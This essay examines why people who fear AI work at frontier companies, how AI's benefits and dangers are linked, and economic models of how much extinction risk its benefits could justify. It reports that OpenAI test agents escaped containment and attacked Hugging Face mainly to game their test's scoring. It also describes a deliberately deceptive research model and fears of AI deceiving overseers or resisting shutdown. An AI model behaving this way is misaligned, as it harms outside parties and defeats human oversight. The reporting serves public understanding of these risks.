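# Frontier AI progress as both destabilising and beneficial, and the case for working at the companies that build it

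## Why people who fear AI work at the companies building it

Many of the people who think artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone work for the companies that build it. Their position drew wide public attention in September 2026, when one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. He announced his departure on the social network X on 8 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of failing to act responsibly. He thought that many of OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but carried on because, as TechSpot quotes him, "they believe no one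 else will act responsibly". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested.

Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces his post, which says that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He kept his job, and said afterwards that the risk from today's models was low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the 10% is his own figure and not Anthropic's. His colleague Samuel Marks, also writing for himself, added that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial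 pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reads the exchange between Coxon and Hubinger as a disagreement over one argument, that no company can stop alone without handing the lead to whichever competitor worries least. Hubinger still found this a good enough reason to stay, but Coxon no longer did. Other staff have stayed while asking for a slowdown, as more than 1,300 employees of AI companies did in a letter that July.

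### The companies and the work

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models of its time. This debate centres on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021. They said they wanted a company that put safety first from the start, Vox reported in 2023.

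Anthropic's founders thought that studying only other firms' models would not work. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders and a former physics professor, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the shortage of experiments on frontier models. Frontier models are expensive to build, so a firm that wants one for its experiments has to attract investors and compete for customers, as Anthropic did. Investors valued it at $4.1 billion in mid-2023, and by September 2026 it was preparing to list its shares at a value that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan.

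Capabilities research, such as Coxon's pretraining work, makes AI models able to do more. Safety research is meant to keep them from causing serious harm. It includes Hubinger's field, alignment research, in which researchers try to give models the aims their makers intend. In 2023, Hubinger was trying to build a version of Claude that would lie. He planned to give it an open goal of being helpful to the user and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether the standard method of correcting a model's behaviour, further training guided by human ratings, would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume the answer, since the standard method might work.

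An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its makers did not intend. A case from July 2026 shows what this can look like. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports their finding that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it.

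Hubinger and Coxon fear that a system with unintended aims, if it were far more capable than the people in charge of it, might deceive them, copy itself elsewhere or resist attempts to shut it down. They also fear that AI could become that capable quickly. Once AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement, progress accelerates and leaves less time to find and correct faults. The worst result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This includes futures in which everyone survives but has no say in what happens, and catastrophes that people cause on purpose, for instance by using AI to design a biological weapon.

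### How likely they think it is

Hubinger's figure is near the low end of those insiders have made public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss. Marcus Williams of OpenAI has reportedly given odds of 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

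Nanda and Irving gave their numbers in interviews they chose to do with the non-profit Palisade Research, which recorded current and former staff of frontier companies. Palisade concedes that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that a disproportionate number were safety researchers.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, as she recounts in the group's *FAQ*. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the method and results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues for AI research in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and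 severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

With a response rate of one in ten, the results could be biased in either direction. The sample probably includes too few people from the frontier companies, which have been publishing less and less in those venues. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of talking up the danger to raise their valuations, but that would not easily explain a median of 10% among respondents who mostly work elsewhere. The respondents disagreed on what to do. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than today's, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

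A number of this kind, which people in the field call a "p(doom)", is a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of ten. Insurers can base their figures for house fires on a count of past fires, but there is nothing comparable to count here. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in founding modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. That is a good reason not to treat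 10% as a finding, but people deciding where to work still need a rough view of the danger.

Part of the spread comes from people answering different questions, even when they give the same figure of 10%. Hubinger sees at least a 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years. The 10% in the AI Impacts survey has no deadline and covers permanent disempowerment as well as death. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on a panel questioned in May and June 2026 gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That estimate assumes rapid AI progress up to 2030, and it drops to 2% if progress is slow.

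The panel is much less worried than Hubinger. Its median estimate for that smaller disaster is 5% by 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly. Extinction would almost certainly involve a disaster of at least that size, so the median expert must think extinction is less than half as likely as Hubinger does, even though the panel's forecast covers about fourteen more years.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In the 2022 edition of the AI Impacts survey, Nolan notes, the typical answer was 5% when the question was about AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when it specified that this happened because humans had lost control of AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Differences of a few percentage points between such surveys therefore deserve little weight.

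Experts would still disagree if they all answered the same question, because they expect different things of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist. It traces the range partly to different assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how well institutions will respond. Familiarity with the arguments also plays some part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least worried. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people, or perhaps mainly worried people study them. Self-selection can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before a public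 event on the subject at Harvard was around 50%.

### The argument in six premises

Whether a high estimate is a reason to leave or to stay depends on whether the person's work adds to the danger or reduces it. Nanda says he would quit if he did not believe that his work directly lowered the risk. His reasoning, combined with what Kaplan told Vox and what Coxon reports of his former colleagues, gives an argument with six premises.

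1. AI can bring great good or great harm.
2. Which of these it brings depends on how people build it.
3. Others will build it regardless.
4. People at the frontier can improve the outcome.
5. They improve it by more than their work adds to the danger.
6. Taking part is morally permissible.

If all six premises hold, someone who fears AI has good reason to work at a frontier company and does no wrong by working there. Critics can deny each premise separately, and those who reject the conclusion often agree on little else. LeCun's estimate in effect denies the harmful half of premise 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever builds it. If they are right, premise 2 is very hard to defend. Irving questions how companies use premise 3. He thinks they exaggerate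 how trapped they are in a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Someone who shares his view may doubt that people inside the companies can do enough, and so doubt premise 4.

Premises 4 and 5 are also harder to defend for some jobs than for others. A researcher who looks for deception in models the company would train anyway adds little to the models' capabilities. A pretraining researcher increases those capabilities directly, so the work needs some further benefit to offset this, such as keeping a more careful company in the lead. Hubinger, who stayed, does safety research, and Coxon, who left, did capabilities research, so the two could accept the same argument and still reach different conclusions about their own work.

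Premise 6 does not follow from the other five. A person might accept that a company makes catastrophe less likely and still believe it has no right to risk the lives of people who never consented. Coxon comes close to this view when he says, in The Next Web's paraphrase, that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

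## How the same progress can do great good and great damage

Amodei describes the good AI could do in his long essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), and the harm it could do in another, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). In both he imagines the same system, which he calls "powerful AI" or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

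The hopeful essay relies most on biology, Amodei's former field. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei concludes that the main shortage is talent, and guesses that powerful AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts it could go much faster, because cells take time to grow and experiments have to build on one another.

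On that schedule, he expects medicine to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make the list. He also runs a company whose value depends partly on such hopes, and he concedes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits.

In the later essay, Amodei imagines the country of geniuses appearing in about 2027 and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might have hostile aims. It might help terrorists, or help a dictator or a company seize power. Even if it only traded peacefully, it could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could destabilise societies in ways nobody foresaw. Amodei still thinks the odds of overcoming these dangers are good.

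Both essays describe the same AI because three mechanisms tie its benefits to its dangers. The same skill can be used to help or to harm, AI's capabilities can grow faster than societies adapt to them, and the advantage can become concentrated among a few people or groups.

### What AI had delivered by late 2026

AI's advances have been most visible in mathematics. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. By September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields medalists accepted that AI could solve major unsolved problems. They objected that AI companies' push to solve famous problems harms the field, because solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

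AI weather forecasting is already useful to people outside research. Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). That gives a coastal town roughly an extra day to prepare. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools.

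Most of the hoped-for medical benefits have not arrived yet. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug for lung scarring, and in September 2026 it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval. The company reports in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that the lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well.

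Amodei's account of what limits AI would predict this pattern. A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and a hurricane forecast can be checked within days, but a drug must be tested in people for years. The results of 2026 therefore support his view that intelligence speeds up some work enormously, but they provide little evidence yet about whether a century of medical progress will happen in a decade.

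### One skill, opposite ends

A flaw in a program can let an outsider take control of it, and finding the flaw takes the same skill whether the finder plans to fix it or exploit it. A defender then has to write a patch, test it and get everyone who runs the program to install it, while an attacker has to build a working attack and find one machine without the patch.

AI has made software flaws easier to find, and fixing them is now the slow step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, against 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing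 Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

The rise in reported software flaws extends well beyond one company. By mid-November, the public record for 2026 held more than 100,000 flaws, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that VulnCheck credits AI with most of the rise and says attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. Even so, a steady share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws.

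Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how quickly fixes reach vulnerable machines. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, to hold up fairly well. They worry more about power grids and waterworks. Operators often cannot interrupt these systems to update them, and some of the firms that wrote the software no longer exist, so known flaws can remain unfixed for years or even decades.

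Amodei is more hopeful about software than about biology, where a released virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. He argues that the people now able to make a biological weapon are mostly highly trained, have careers to lose, and seldom want to kill at random. A model that talked an untrained person through the work would give that ability to someone without the training. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas, and the company added filters that block such help. The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that the people most inclined to mass murder may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, even with a model's help. He calls this flimsy protection because one person with enough patience would be sufficient.

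### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 used the same skill in a way no attacker or defender had chosen. OpenAI had reduced some of their safeguards for the test. Drawing on OpenAI's technical account, Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that the agents shared information and coordinated without human direction. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its machines, took full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code.

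The harm was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) notes that the agents reached five customer datasets and some internal credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampered software that had gone out to users. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

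People who work on AI safety still had reason to take the episode seriously, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to get around the scoring of their test, and nobody had told them to. Researchers had worried for years that a system given a harmless goal might do damage in pursuit of it, and now one had done so outside a laboratory. The measures meant to contain the agents failed, and OpenAI was slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July.

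Because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, the incident is weak evidence about the products people use every day, but better evidence about what happens inside companies that test dangerous skills. AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted monitoring first raised the alarm, and AI agents helped its staff reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

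### Faster than institutions can adapt

A society can live with a dangerous technology if it has time to write laws, build defences and retrain workers. AI progress has been shortening that time. METR, a testing group, measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. METR's main measure requires a model to succeed only half the time, so a company could not safely hand over these tasks unchecked, but the trend looks the same at a success rate of 80%.

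People can be very slow to adopt defences they already understand. Companies that make DNA to order could check whether a customer has asked for part of a deadly virus. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. When he wrote, no US federal rule required them to check.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They ask readers to imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, with people making decisions no faster than they did. At that rate, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about thirty-one hours. New weapons, new forms of surveillance and questions about the rights of digital minds would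 arrive in quick succession, and some of the decisions would be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think people can leave all of this to later AI systems, since some of the decisions will have to be made before those systems exist.

Amodei expects a similar shock for workers. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Past economies absorbed larger changes. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and hardly any do now. But that shift took generations, and displaced farmers could move to factory work that machines did not yet do. A junior analyst who loses a job to AI may find that AI can also do the entry-level work in law and consulting.

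### Advantage in few hands

If AI can do the work of skilled people, whoever owns the most computer chips can field the largest workforce. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to change what makes a state powerful, and they fear military surprises above all. A state far ahead in AI might find its rivals' nuclear submarines, or build a defence that stops their missiles. Nuclear peace has rested partly on each side's ability to strike back. A state that could take that ability from its rivals would hold what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly.

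If one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to stop the project early. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate its rivals. The rivals could start by spying and bribing insiders, then secretly spoil training runs, openly attack power supplies and finally bomb the datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues think datacentres are so hard to protect that the threat of sabotage already holds the great powers back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want states to stabilise it with inspections and agreed warnings.

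*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes deterrence as promising, but warns that it could become unstable and escalate into war. The danger would grow if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, because the threat of missiles would then be the only deterrent left.

Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies will gain predominance in AI and use it to contain autocracies, partly by denying China advanced chips. This is hard to reconcile with the standoff, because if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a rival might see such a lead as a bid for dominance that it should sabotage. But holding the democracies back could, if Amodei is right, hand the lead to a government that already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He concedes that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead.

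AI could also shift the balance of power within a country. A dictator with automated weapons and surveillance would need far fewer soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. Citizens have influence because the economy depends on their work, and that influence would weaken if AI did most of the work instead. Amodei warns that elected governments could misuse automated weapons and surveillance too, and that AI companies, including his own, might abuse such power.

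### When AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement would make each of these problems worse. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at a hundred times human pace, copied 10,000 times. If this sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. New capabilities, helpful and harmful, would appear before anyone had studied the last ones. Legislators and security teams would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. A rival six months behind would trail by what now takes five years to develop. Hendrycks and colleagues think that starting such a process at full speed with present safeguards would probably end in a loss of control.

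Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. A typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain, since more lines of code do not mean better work. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, and the company suspects the true figure is somewhat lower.

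Choosing what to work on is the harder test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see the outcome, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude can often improve on a mistake, but it does not yet match a good researcher's judgement. Anthropic says full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

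OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), in September. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. For every day its research staff worked, AI agents did 3.1 workdays of effort. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Both companies sell these systems, so they have a reason to report large effects.

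Faster coding shortens only the coding part of a project. If a project takes nine days of coding and one of review, instant coding would cut the total from ten days to one, but the day of review would remain. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

The sceptics apply much the same reasoning to the whole economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much and as slowly as electricity did. A company can invent a method in months, but people then have to build products from it, learn to trust them and reorganise their work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their factories, which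 took decades. Caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals. On this view, institutions will have time to adapt, and governments should make society more resilient instead of preparing for a sudden superintelligence.

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this. About a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 16% of US employees used it daily. The share of companies that saw any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37% in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. Even programmers, who adopted AI early, have run into bottlenecks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity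 — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Amodei replies that slow adoption only delays AI's effects. He says his forecast for office jobs already allows for that delay, and he expects start-ups built around AI to overtake firms that are slow to adopt it. His five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

The sceptics' argument is weaker on attacks than on jobs, because a hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI can still be attacked with it in the meantime. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break in. Slow adoption may even make the damage worse by delaying defences. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders can search their own code for flaws before attackers do, and that Hugging Face did catch the intruders. But Hugging Face is an AI company with AI-assisted monitoring, while the waterworks that Hendrycks and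 colleagues worry about may be running software that nobody has updated in years.

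## How much risk the benefits could justify

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might still want the world to build advanced AI, if the likely outcome is good enough. The simplest way to find the highest risk worth taking is to compare building it with never building it. Let V be the value of life if AI goes well, W the value of life if nobody ever builds it, and p the probability that it kills everyone, with death counting as zero. Building it has an expected value of (1 − p)V, which exceeds W only if p is below 1 − W/V. That limit is 50% if AI would make life twice as valuable, and about 9% if it would make life only a tenth more valuable.

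The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that the average person now alive has 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so that people would live about 1,400 more years on average. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years to those 40, the limit would be 33%. If people lived to 150, as Amodei hopes, the average person, who is now a little over 30, would have about 120 years left, and the limit would be 67%.

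Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach. If we also count future generations, and humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years at its present size, extinction would destroy 100,000 years of future people's lives for each person alive today. Adding that number to both V and W lowers the limit from 97% to 1.3%.

The limit rises again if AI would improve those future lives too. If it doubled their value, the limit would be back near 50%. But a person who cares about the distant future can accept that much risk to have AI at some point and still see almost no reason to hurry. If people built it fifty years later at a lower risk, nearly all future generations would still get the benefits, and the loss would fall on those who died waiting.

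Assigning every catastrophe a value of zero is also a simplification. People who survived under an AI's control might still have lives worth living, which would raise the limit on acceptable risk, but lives of inescapable servitude could be worse than death, which would lower it.

### Income and survival

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), measures the benefits of AI first in income and then in longer lives. Jones imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it runs. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for a year is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's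 consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so running the AI is worthwhile.

As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to further income. Jones would stop the AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss from extinction then equals the gain from growth. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being however rich people already are. People would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, they would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk of extinction.

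Jones says he made up the 1% annual risk. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss in the first year is 12% and the gain is only 10%, so nobody should start the AI under either assumption.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking for each set of benefits. "Longer lives" means that the death rate halves from 1% a year to 0.5%, and average lifespan doubles from 100 years to 200.

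| What each doubling of income adds | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the middle row, even infinite income would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because a year of life today scores 6 and no income can raise that score above 7. Jumping straight to 7 would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that gain anyway. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because they add whole years, which is also what extinction takes away.

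Jones finds the top row unappealing, and much of the economic literature favours assumptions like those in the lower two. In those two rows, no amount of money would justify the 10% chance of extinction that Hubinger treats as a minimum, but doubling lifespans would. The case for accepting a risk of that size therefore depends mainly on medical benefits, most of which had not arrived by late 2026.

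Giving more weight to the future lowers the highest acceptable risk if the only benefit is infinite income, from 7.1% to 3.1% in one of Jones' examples. If people also live longer, the same change raises the limit above 90%. The limit rises partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler case, with a fixed number of births and no discounting of the future, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%, as in the basic formula when V is twice W.

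Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse because it leaves nobody to carry on, so they would accept less risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden's essay (2024) extends *The A.I. Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. He later found an error in his code, and his corrected results from August 2025 favour a pause under some assumptions.

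### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Jones' model also assumes that a world without advanced AI has no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that halting technological progress is dangerous too if any risky technology already exists. Suppose a society has weapons that could destroy it, no good defence against them, and a 0.2% chance of disaster each year. If it needs 100 years to develop the defence, the total risk is about 18%. If all its research goes twice as fast, it needs 50 years and the total risk is about 9.5%.

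Wealth may also reduce risk, because richer people miss a little consumption less and so will give up more of it for safety. Risk could then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in some countries that grew rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

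This result depends on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every field equally, including defences. A frontier AI company speeds up one technology, and the record on software flaws in 2026 suggests that defences do not automatically keep up.

For faster progress to reduce a danger, the danger must also come from time spent at a risky stage. But people take the risk of launching a misaligned superintelligence once, however quickly they get there. Arriving twice as fast would not halve that risk, and could raise it by leaving less time for safety research.

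Finally, the argument assumes that somebody can choose safety over growth. In a 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, then an early draft by Aschenbrenner alone, one reader objected that countries may pay for dangerous technology, however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. Aschenbrenner conceded in the draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth adds enough danger and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a general halt to technology would be safe, but much less support for a race to superintelligence.

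### What a year's delay costs

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to give up advanced AI forever. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The practical choice is usually between building it now and building it later. If AI would bring the same benefits either way, V and W matter much less, and the main question for people alive today is which date gives them a better chance of living to see those benefits.

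If launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, someone alive today has an 80% chance of surviving the launch. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so launching in a year gives a chance of (1 − p′) × 0.992, where p′ is the risk by then. This exceeds 0.8 only if p′ is below about 19.35%. A year's delay therefore improves the chance of survival only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points.

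Counting lives gives much the same answer. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI had an 80% chance of saving all of those people and a 20% chance of killing them, the expected loss from a year's delay would be about 50 million lives. In a world of 8 billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.65 percentage points would save about as many in expectation.

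Waiting is easier to justify when the risk is higher. To be worthwhile, a year's delay has to remove about 7% of the danger if the risk is 10%, and 40% of it if the risk is 2%. Below 0.8%, a year's delay is not justified even if it makes AI perfectly safe, so someone who shares LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% should think that waiting would waste lives.

The example leaves out future generations, who would gain from a safer launch and lose almost nothing from the delay. It also assumes that AI would save everyone who would otherwise die. If the treatments worked for only half of those people, or reached only half, half as many people would die because of the delay.

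The calculation also leaves out considerations that favour speed. A war or engineered pandemic that AI might have helped prevent could happen during the extra year. The year might not make AI safer, and p′ could be higher than p if a less careful developer used the time to catch up. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether anyone may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

### Bostrom's timetable

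Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and who may die while waiting for a better surgeon. His model in effect repeats the one-year test continuously, assuming that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%, which correspond to 40 and 1,400 years of remaining life. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%.

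The table shows how long they should wait in some of his cases.

| Danger removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

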